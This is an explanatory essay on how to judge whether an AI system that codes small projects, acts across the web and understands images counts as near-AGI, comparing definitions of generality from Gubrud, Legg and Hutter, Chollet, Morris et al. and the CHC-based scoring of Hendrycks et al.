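# What Counts as Near-AGI: Judging a System That Codes Small Projects, Acts Across the Web and Understands Images

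## The question and the system to be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth of human intelligence, unlike AI that does one job, such as playing chess. Researchers and companies have never agreed on how broad a machine's abilities must be, or how well it must perform across them, so they also disagree about whether AGI exists yet. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that it did. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasted his remark with recent research papers that conclude the opposite. Huang repeated the claim in September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

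An older and smaller case makes the disagreement easier to examine. In *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don’t call it that)*, posted on 4 January on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI, Zoellner (2023) argued that AI had passed the average human in intelligence. One commenter summarised the view of forecasters who still expected AGI to take fifteen years or more. As the commenter understood them, they thought it would take that long to get software that runs on $10 an hour of hardware and is more useful than a remote human worker at any relevant task.

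Another commenter replied that eight of Nvidia's A100 chips already rented for $8.80 an hour. This person imagined combining three existing programs (the chatbot ChatGPT, DeepMind's competition-programming system AlphaCode, and Google's image generator Imagen) and removing ChatGPT's handicaps, such as its lack of web access. The commenter then asked, "How much worse do you really think that would be" than an executive assistant hired from an agency?

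The question is partly whether a customer would get less for the money. A system could do well on that test and still be very unlike a person in other respects. The reply was that such a system might do better than human workers at some jobs and worse at others. That is probably right, but it leaves open whether the system is near AGI.

### The three-ability system

The comment thread's example is too vague for testing definitions, and two parts of it need changing. AlphaCode solved competition puzzles, which come with a precise description and tests for checking the answer, whereas an assistant who codes has to produce something that somebody can use. Imagen draws pictures from descriptions but doesn't interpret them, which an assistant has to do when a client sends a photograph of a receipt. The example used here is therefore a single system that codes small projects, acts across the web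 and understands images, referred to as the three-ability system.

A small project here is a programming task that would take a skilled person between a few hours and about a day, with a description clear enough that two people would mostly agree on whether the result is right. The time limit refers to a person's work because the system may finish in minutes. A script that gathers a shop's monthly sales files into one table and charts them would count, as would a simple booking page for a dentist. Taking over a bank's payment software would not, nor would working out which software the bank ought to have.

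METR measures what AI systems can do. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) puts most of the tasks used for its original time horizons at eight hours or less for human contractors. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The small project is therefore about as large as the tasks in that early testing.

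Acting across the web covers searching, filling in forms, making bookings and handling accounts on a user's behalf. For example, the system finds a train that arrives before ten, buys the ticket, and changes it when the user's meeting moves. Explaining how to do this would not be enough. Understanding images covers photographs, charts and screens. Screens are included because much of the web makes sense only to someone who can see it. For example, a sighted user can see from a greyed-out button that a form is incomplete, which may not be stated in the page's text.

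These abilities also require a command of language, even if no one lists it, because people can only give errands to a system that follows ordinary written requests. Some of whatever generality the system has may well lie in its command of language rather than in coding or making bookings.

The specification deliberately leaves open whether the system learns on the job, whether its memory lasts, how reliable it is, and whether it can act on the physical world. If a user corrects the system about how one client likes invoices laid out, it may or may not apply the correction to the next invoice. Even if it does, it might have lost the correction a few days later. Reliability matters because "It can book a flight" is true of a system that gets the booking right 99 times in 100, but people will also say it of one that succeeds six times in ten, and no employer would treat the two alike. The system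 may also have no way to act on the physical world.

Some definitions of AGI require one or more of these things. Under such a definition, the most favorable verdict on the three-ability system is that its description gives too little information to decide, which is different from "far from AGI".

### Models, agents and harnesses

Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but had no other useful ability. General AI is at the other end of the scale, and there is no agreed point between them at which a system stops being narrow. A system that codes small projects, acts across the web and understands images has abilities too varied for it to be narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but whether it is general depends on what generality requires.

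A model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and reacts to the results. For example, an agent booking a train ticket online might find that one train is full and try the next. A model becomes an agent largely through its harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The three-ability system has to be an agent because errands on the web take many steps, and some of them go wrong.

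The harness can greatly change a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to infer the goal and plan its actions without instructions in words. According to the AGI Society's review, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% there with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the group that evaluated it. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%, and either number could fairly be given as the model's score.

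One option is to judge the whole system, including its built-in tools. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, partly because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate cleanly. They concede the awkward consequence that the intelligence a tester credits to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

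The whole-system view seems right for the three-ability system. A hired assistant also uses a laptop, and the customer has no reason to care which component read the chart. On this view, the separate models in the original question can also count as one system if their harness lets them work on the same task. Programs that need a person to carry results between them would not qualify, because that person would be doing part of the assistant's job.

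### Where the term came from

The term AGI is older than any of these systems. Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* used it in discussing how new technologies could set off arms races. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, which could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. Burnell and colleagues leave out the words "industrial or military" when they quote this definition, so it reads more like a general description of minds than it does in Gubrud's paper.

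The name spread independently of Gubrud's paper. In the early 2000s, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would annoy people because, as he conceded in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is real AI in its own sense. He asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so".

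The editors could have used "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same idea. Goertzel says they passed it over because it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, which seemed rude to the builders of a champion chess AI, and because philosophers already used the phrase for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He was not fully satisfied with "artificial general intelligence" either. He noted that no real intelligence is totally general, because every system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

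Accounts differ on why researchers wanted the term AGI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue among researchers who felt that the field had become absorbed in single tasks and had lost sight of its original aim of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that separated researchers doing meaningful work from those supposedly wasting their time, although she points out that some of the narrow work later helped advance machine intelligence. The two accounts are compatible, since the term could remind the field of its original aim while also insulting researchers who worked on narrow tasks.

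In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) presented the term as a name for a previously unnamed body of work. They wrote that its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence in the short term set it apart from ordinary AI research. In that sense, AGI is a research programme rather than a test that a given machine could pass. The book also described the systems this work aimed to build. They would understand and control themselves to some degree, solve varied problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

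Gubrud's definition emphasizes whether a machine can take over a person's work, while the 2007 book's description emphasizes, among other things, whether it can learn to do what nobody built it to do. The three-ability system takes over some of a person's work, but its description doesn't say whether it can learn in that way, so the two oldest uses of the term already lead to different answers about this system.

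Mitchell observes that common definitions of AGI later changed again. As machines kept struggling to handle physical objects, the definitions dropped the physical world and came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. That change favours the three-ability system, which does all its work at such a computer. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term, once confined to technical papers, has since spread well beyond them and its meaning has shifted.

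### What the question asks

By December 2026, a system that can code small projects, use websites and understand images is modest, since the leading agents do all three routinely. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in unfamiliar environments goes beyond anything these abilities require. The case is still useful because the system's capabilities are fixed, which leaves only the meaning of "AGI" in dispute. Arguments over whether the newest model is AGI are usually about both what the model can do and what the term means.

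The question "Would this be close to AGI?" combines several questions, and people who answer it differently may be answering different ones.

Part of the question is whether the system is general. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system handles and whether it can handle tasks absent from its training. They argue that using one word for all eight gives a false impression of consensus, and they want the field to give up AGI as its guiding goal.

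"Human level" also depends on which humans are meant. Zoellner wrote about the average person and cited an AI score in the 52nd percentile on the SAT, the American college admission test. The commenter asked about a paid professional. Burnell and colleagues propose a third standard, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could outscore most of that sample on written tests and still be a poor hire, or it could be an excellent hire for a narrow set of duties and fail at things that almost any adult can do.

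"Close" also needs a unit. A system may be near AGI in score, in time or in the number of missing parts, and these measures can differ widely. A system that lacks one ability could take longer to reach AGI than a system that lacks five, if nobody knows how to build the one and the five need only a year of routine engineering.

The novelist Robin Sloan argues in *Winter Garden* that if you find yourself distinguishing kinds of generality, you are already looking at AGI. That rule would make this assessment unnecessary. It has some merit, since nobody needed to draw such distinctions about Deep Blue. But it works only if AGI requires breadth and no particular standard of performance, and Gubrud's 1997 definition already required both breadth and a standard of performance.

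## What makes intelligence general

Researchers mostly define generality as either breadth or the ability to learn. Under the first definition, a system is general if it does well at many different tasks. Under the second, it is general if it can learn tasks that nobody prepared it for. A person who has breadth must also be able to learn, since nobody is born knowing how to play chess or fill in a tax return. But a machine can do many things without being able to learn new ones, because its developers can build in many skills beforehand.

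### Breadth as a weighted sum

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the most exact account of breadth in *Universal Intelligence*. They gathered experts' informal definitions of intelligence, took the common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed that ability as a formula.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a right guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. Nobody explains the rules to the agent, so it has to learn from the rewards which actions earn more reward, much as an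 animal in training does.

The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a trillion random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Legg and Hutter call the total, Υ (capital upsilon), universal intelligence.

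The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments have the most weight, agents that reason this way will do well on average.

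The scheme sensibly gives Deep Blue a low score. Deep Blue would collect nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe, and the machine would get little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest and 0 in the others, while a generalist scores 0.7 in all three.

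| | 2 bits (weight 0.25) | 5 bits (weight 0.031) | 10 bits (weight 0.001) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | about 0.20 |

The specialist wins, and the generalist would have to score about 0.89 everywhere to match it. With equal weights the generalist would win by 0.7 to 0.33, so the ranking of these two agents depends entirely on the weights. The full measure is less lopsided than this example because it includes many simple environments, and a specialist would fail in most of them.

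The weights in turn depend on what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to write the descriptions. If the 2-bit environment takes 10 bits in another language and the 10-bit environment takes 2, the specialist scores 0.001 and the generalist still scores 0.20. Switching languages can change the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. Eight bits is small compared with the length of such a program, but a change of that size reverses the ranking here.

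Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machine is simple, and they say nobody has found an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for their formula. If this more basic objection is right, agreeing on a reference machine would not help much, because the formula's preference for simplicity would still lack support.

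The definition is also hard to turn into a test, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The 2007 paper suggests testing agents on a large random sample of environments and counting a program's running time as well as its length, which makes the complexity computable.

The formula gives a strange result for the three-ability system. A railway company's website is an environment that would surely take more than a thousand bits to describe, so its weight would be below 2^(−1000). Booking every train perfectly would add practically nothing to the system's score. The score would depend almost entirely on how the system handles tiny, unexplained games like the one with the coins, and we can't tell from its three abilities how well it would play them. It might do rather well, since it could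 write a program to look for patterns in the rewards, but this is a guess.

Judging whether a system is general requires choosing how much weight to give each task. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) treats generality as average performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within a stated budget of computing, memory and time. Majumdar proves that no notion of AGI is independent of that distribution, and that an arbitrarily small change in it can make a system no longer general. For example, if the threshold is success at 90% of tasks, a system that succeeds at 90.5% is general. If one task in a hundred then changes from a kind it can do to a kind it can't, its success rate falls to 89.5% and it no longer qualifies. A claim that a system is general is therefore incomplete without a list of tasks and their weights.

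### Levels and grades

One response is to give up on neutrality and use tasks that people do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for instance, weights ten human mental abilities at 10% each. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, most of them then at Google DeepMind, propose a grid that rates a system's performance separately from its breadth.

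| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | people doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
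| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in it, which is a harder test than a comparison with all adults. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't raise it. Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI" because they wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They matched the next level, "Competent AGI", to most earlier ideas of AGI.

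Much depends here on the word "most." Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list, whether any should be compulsory, and what share of them a system must pass, although they expect that share to be very high but below 100%. Their grid therefore defines performance exactly but leaves generality, the part in dispute, rather vague.

The paper on levels makes two decisions about breadth. Physical tasks are optional, and abilities such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help are prerequisites. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call the exclusion of physical tasks unexplained and point out that such tasks are no harder to measure than mental ones. The paper on levels does note that most definitions concentrate on mental tasks and that robots lag behind, but machines being bad at something is an odd reason not to require it.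 Making physical tasks optional helps the three-ability system.

Where the system belongs on the grid depends on how one reads the columns. The narrow column is for "clearly scoped" tasks or sets of tasks. Even if the system codes, runs errands and reads images as well as the median skilled adult, calling it a Competent narrow system with three specialities seems wrong, because it follows ordinary written requests, and errands involve letter-writing, arithmetic, comparing prices and much else. If it is at least as good as an unskilled person at most desk tasks, it is Emerging AGI, the same level as the chatbots of 2023. Competent AGI requires median skilled performance at most cognitive tasks and the ability to learn new skills, and the system's description guarantees neither.

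A scale with only two settings for breadth handles such a system badly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the levels a valuable starting point but treat generality as a matter of degree. Above a zero for systems that can't do anything, they have five grades:

- G.1: one task, such as a single game
- G.2: a closely related set of tasks, such as board games
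- G.3: several domains that call on different mental abilities
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks

They put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model they assess with tools such as browser control, at G.3. Claude is their closest example to the system that codes small projects, acts across the web and understands images, which clearly belongs at G.3 too.

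More surprisingly, they also give G.3 to ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat. In their profiles, the model with tools is ahead in autonomy, effect on its surroundings and complexity of goals, but not in generality. On this view, the ability to act across the web makes the three-ability system more of an agent but not more general. That ability is probably why the system seems so much more like a colleague than a chatbot does. The view seems a little too strict, since a system that can use a browser can do kinds of work that a chatbot can only describe, but it is a fair warning against treating every new ability as extra breadth.

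Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades give more detail about breadth but less about performance, because they require an agent to operate "successfully" in a domain without setting a percentile. Whether an agent moves from G.3 to G.4 also depends on how the evaluator divides human thought into domains. Someone who counts accounting and tax law as two domains will reach a different majority from someone who counts them as one.

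### Generality as learning

Morris and colleagues require a system to be able to learn, because no developer can prepare it for every possible use. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, goes further and equates intelligence with learning.

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited practice. A high score may then show how much effort they spent on that task, but very little about how the system would do on another. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has already encountered.

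The definition is easiest to follow with an example, such as learning a new board game.

1. The task presents situations, here board positions, and scores the responses.
2. The system produces what Chollet calls a skill program, which does the playing. The program is a frozen copy of what the system has learned so far. With a neural network, the training procedure is the system and the trained network is the skill program.
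3. In the training phase, the program responds to a position, the task returns a score and perhaps other feedback, and the system updates itself and produces a new program. This repeats many times.
4. In the evaluation phase, the last program faces fresh positions without any further help from the system. Its average result over all possible evaluations is its skill.
5. The tester compares that skill with the priors and experience that went into it. Tasks can also have different values, so that skill at things people care about counts for more.

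Two systems might start with the same knowledge and both learn to win 80% of their games against the same opponent, one after 100 practice games and the other after 100,000. They would tie on a test of skill, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A third system might win 80% from its first game because its developers wrote the strategy into it. It would get little credit for needing no practice, because it started with most of the answer.

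Legg and Hutter had already argued against putting efficiency into the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. This argument is about computing resources, and they add that agents which learn quickly from data do score higher on their measure, so it doesn't directly contradict Chollet. They disagree with him about built-in knowledge. An agent gets full credit for it in Legg and Hutter's sum over environments, whereas Chollet counts it against the agent.

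Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only true one, and that claim would be hard to defend. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises the doubt that everyday intelligence reduces to efficient learning, while accepting that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself. That seems right, since a retired judge may be slow to learn a new card game and still give excellent advice on a contract, which most people would call intelligent.

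The three-ability system fits Chollet's framework well. When someone describes a new task, the system writes a program to do it, which is nearly a literal case of producing a skill program. How much intelligence this shows depends on how far the task is from anything in the system's training. A script for a file format invented last week is therefore a better test than a booking page for a dentist, which resembles thousands of existing pages. The test is better still if the system has only a few sample files to work from.

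### A test with no instructions

Chollet's paper introduced ARC, a benchmark of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that connects the grids in each pair, and applies it to a new grid. The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is what developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as the expectation that objects persist, a sense of small numbers and basic geometry. They use no language or learned symbols, not even arrows.

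The later ARC-AGI-3 test comes without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it when the harness kept Astra's reasoning between requests, and 62.7% when the harness did not. According to the AGI Society, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

The gap between the two scores makes sense for a test of learning, because an agent that loses its reasoning after each request has to work out again what it had already discovered. Retaining what one has learned is part of learning, so the higher score seems the better guide to what the whole system can do.

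The number of actions may be the more important result. Actions are the agent's experience inside the test, so using fewer than a person does is close to what Chollet means by efficiency. In 2019, Chollet thought that the deep-learning models of the time generalised only to situations very like their training data, but he left open whether later models might do better. Astra's result is strong evidence that later models do, at least in small artificial worlds.

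ARC Prize cautions that saturating ARC-AGI-3, meaning scoring about as high as the test allows, does not prove that a system is AGI. It describes its aim as measuring progress towards systems that acquire new skills efficiently, and a system can still be far from that goal when it reaches a test's top score.

The action count also leaves out training, and under Chollet's own guidelines, a system with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take the test. A model trained on a large part of the web has much more than a sense of objects and small numbers, although none of that knowledge reveals the goal of a game it has never seen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that tests in this family measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle. Learning how a small game works is also very different from learning a trade, where feedback may take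 months and some of it is misleading. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues listed learning among the abilities that existing benchmarks cover poorly.

A system that failed ARC-AGI-3 badly would lack something that ordinary people have, since the ARC tests are meant to be easy for humans. Passing would be less conclusive, and it is uncertain whether the three-ability system would pass. It must find its way around unfamiliar websites, which is similar to the test in some respects, but on the web its user tells it the goal in words and most of the buttons have labels.

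### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a table. Such a table could never exist in practice. Even an environment with only ten possible observations at each step and twenty steps would require 10^20 entries for the complete histories alone. But the table is logically possible, and it clearly distinguishes the two notions of generality.

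If breadth is what matters, the lookup table is general. Legg and Hutter accept this. They reply that a machine with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

Chollet takes the opposite view of a more modest table, which stores past situations and treats each new one like its nearest match. With unlimited data it could master any video game, since somebody could record the right move for a dense enough sample of positions. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind that skill to whoever worked out the entries. The table itself would still have only a trace of generality, because it would fail in any situation unlike those it had stored.

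Block's table is a harder case for Chollet than this smaller one. To score highly across Legg and Hutter's environments, a table would need entries for every history, including those in which an agent tries something, fails and does better next time. Its behaviour would look exactly like a fast learner's, and it would pass ARC-AGI-3. A tester could deny that it was intelligent only by subtracting what its makers had put in, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

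Suppose the three-ability system writes an excellent stock-control script for a florist. It may have worked out the design from the request or adapted a nearly identical script from its training data. Makers of real systems often disclose little about that data, so outsiders may be unable to tell which happened. A customer who only needs the script can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone judging whether the system could also handle the florist's next, more unusual request.

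### Whether people are general

Another objection to both notions, often associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that human intelligence is itself specialised, so "general" is the wrong word for a machine that matches it.

Chollet gives good evidence for the premise. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to always go to the farthest point next. They solve shape-fitting puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares this to physical fitness. We reasonably say that someone who can run, swim and climb well has general fitness, even though no human body could function on the surface of Venus.

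The point also has a mathematical version, the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is weighted equally. No mind can then be better than another at everything. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. Their reply is sound, but it again raises the question of which weights to use.

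The objection succeeds against universal intelligence but is much weaker against AGI as most people use the term. Goertzel had already conceded that no real intelligence is totally general, and Chollet uses "general AI" for a system whose generality is comparable to a person's. In this usage, "general" describes a very wide range of tasks centred on human interests, which need not include every possible task.

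Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, poses a problem for anyone who wants to use it to decide whether a machine is as general as a person. Legg and Hutter observe that much of the human brain exists to process information from the human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. If not, a machine could come close to the human score and still be useless in an office. Chollet rejects a single absolute scale and concludes that AI should be measured against human tasks and abilities. This seems the better choice for judging near-AGI, although it means accepting that other people may reasonably value different tasks.

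Having specialities therefore doesn't in itself count against the three-ability system. It should be judged on how much of the human range they cover and whether it can extend them. Suppose two systems fit the three-ability description. One was trained on recordings of thousands of booking sites, while the other can usually work out a new site after a few clicks. They do equally well on familiar sites. Then a user asks each to reserve a garden plot from the council, whose website shows the free plots only on a scanned, hand-drawn map, and the first system gets stuck.

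## Comparing an AI with a person, ability by ability

Psychologists have spent more than a century testing people's mental abilities and working out which ones correlate, and they have used the results to draw up lists of abilities. A researcher who wants to know how much of the human range an AI system covers can test it on each ability in such a list and compare its scores with people's. The results form a cognitive profile, which shows the system's strengths and weaknesses. Choosing tasks this way is less arbitrary than drawing up a list from scratch, but the evidence for the list comes from people and may not apply to machines.

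### How psychologists divide up intelligence

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is based on patterns in test results. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, though the link is stronger for some pairs of tests. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is very likely to be good at understanding written passages, but only somewhat more likely than average to be good at picturing a shape from another angle. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find a small number of underlying abilities that would account for these patterns.

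*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes the model's three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. For example, finding a path through a maze on paper draws on spatial scanning, a narrow ability within the broad ability of visual processing. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow this model.

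*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, applies the model to machines. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. The score has ten parts, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
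| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
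| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability into narrower ones and assign points to each. Induction, or discovering a rule from examples, is worth 4 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning. They test it with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. The system gets the puzzles once as pictures and once as written descriptions. On each version, it earns 1 point if it at least matches the median person, or 2 points if it reaches the 90th percentile. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points.

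Other pass marks are simpler. A system earns one point if it makes fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting the cards changes without warning. Many abilities have only sample tasks, and graders judge for themselves whether the system can do them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could therefore reach different totals.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, which is tested with external tools switched off. The tester might introduce the system to several fictional people, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask in a new session about one person's hobby. Another task is to tell the system that a user likes a certain style of punctuation and check, after a week's worth of experiences, whether it still follows that preference without a reminder.

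### Whether the human list fits machines

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally, which they call one of many reasonable choices. People who reason well tend to do well on other mental tests too, which would be a reason to give reasoning extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues don't do this because the same link may not hold in AI systems.

Some evidence supports caution about these comparisons. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with people on 13 kinds of psychological task. It grouped the tasks in advance by mental ability. Such groupings are useful for people because they have predictive value, but they had no reliable advantage over random groupings of the same size in predicting the models' results.

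One of the tasks was the n-back test, in which the test-taker watches a series of items and reports whenever the current one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. Like people, the models reacted more to misleading near-matches than to control items, but they raised far more false alarms over ordinary items than people did. A model may therefore produce a human-like result through a different process, and passing one memory task may be weaker evidence about its memory in general than it would be for a person. Hou and colleagues used text versions of the tasks and tested no closed models, so the finding may not extend to the strongest systems.

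The list of abilities also depends on who adapts CHC. The theory includes abilities involving smell, touch and bodily movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out because they want to measure minds, not sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another proposal based on CHC, keeps a category for the senses and movement but covers memory and speed in a separate measure of performance, outside its domains of ability. Memory accounts for three of the ten rows in *A Definition of AGI*, and another adaptation of CHC could give it far less influence on the total. Without the memory and speed rows in the table above, GPT-5's remaining six scores would average 77%.

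### Scoring the three-ability system

Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure core mental abilities rather than specialised skills with economic value, so coding is not one of their ten abilities, and a system gets no direct credit for building a dentist's booking page. Acting across the web has no row of its own either, but planning is worth 1 point, moving a pointer quickly and accurately is worth another, and reading and vision have their own rows.

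Vision counts for more, but a perfect vision score would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57 to 63. The three-ability system could not get that full gain, because 3 of the 10 vision points are for producing images and short videos. If GPT-5 had understood images perfectly but got no better at producing them, it would have scored 62.

A system with only the skills its three abilities seem to require would score 26 points on a fairly generous count: 10 for reading and writing, 7 for understanding images, 3 for deduction and planning, and 2 each for common sense, arithmetic and holding short texts in mind. A few points for speed might bring it to 30. GPT-4 scored 27, including 8 for general knowledge, even though it could not see images.

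A system with only these three abilities would be hard to build, since developers teach models language with text full of history and science. GPT-5 is a more realistic guide. It could write small programs, had partial vision, and scored a little over halfway up the scale. The three abilities account for a modest part of the total, and most of a real system's score would come from abilities its description leaves out.

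The points bear little relation to usefulness at work. Following preferences and corrections over time is worth 1 point, the same as keeping a musical beat. Yet a user who corrects the three-ability system about the layout of a client's invoices might stop using it if it no longer follows the correction a week later.

### Averages and weakest parts

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on their own total score. A system could score 90 and still have no long-term memory storage, which they compare to amnesia, so they recommend publishing the scores for every ability. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. If that comparison is right, adding up the scores is an odd way to summarise them, because high scores in some abilities can offset a very low score in another.

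The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. GPT-5's scores, which include a zero, have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 0.

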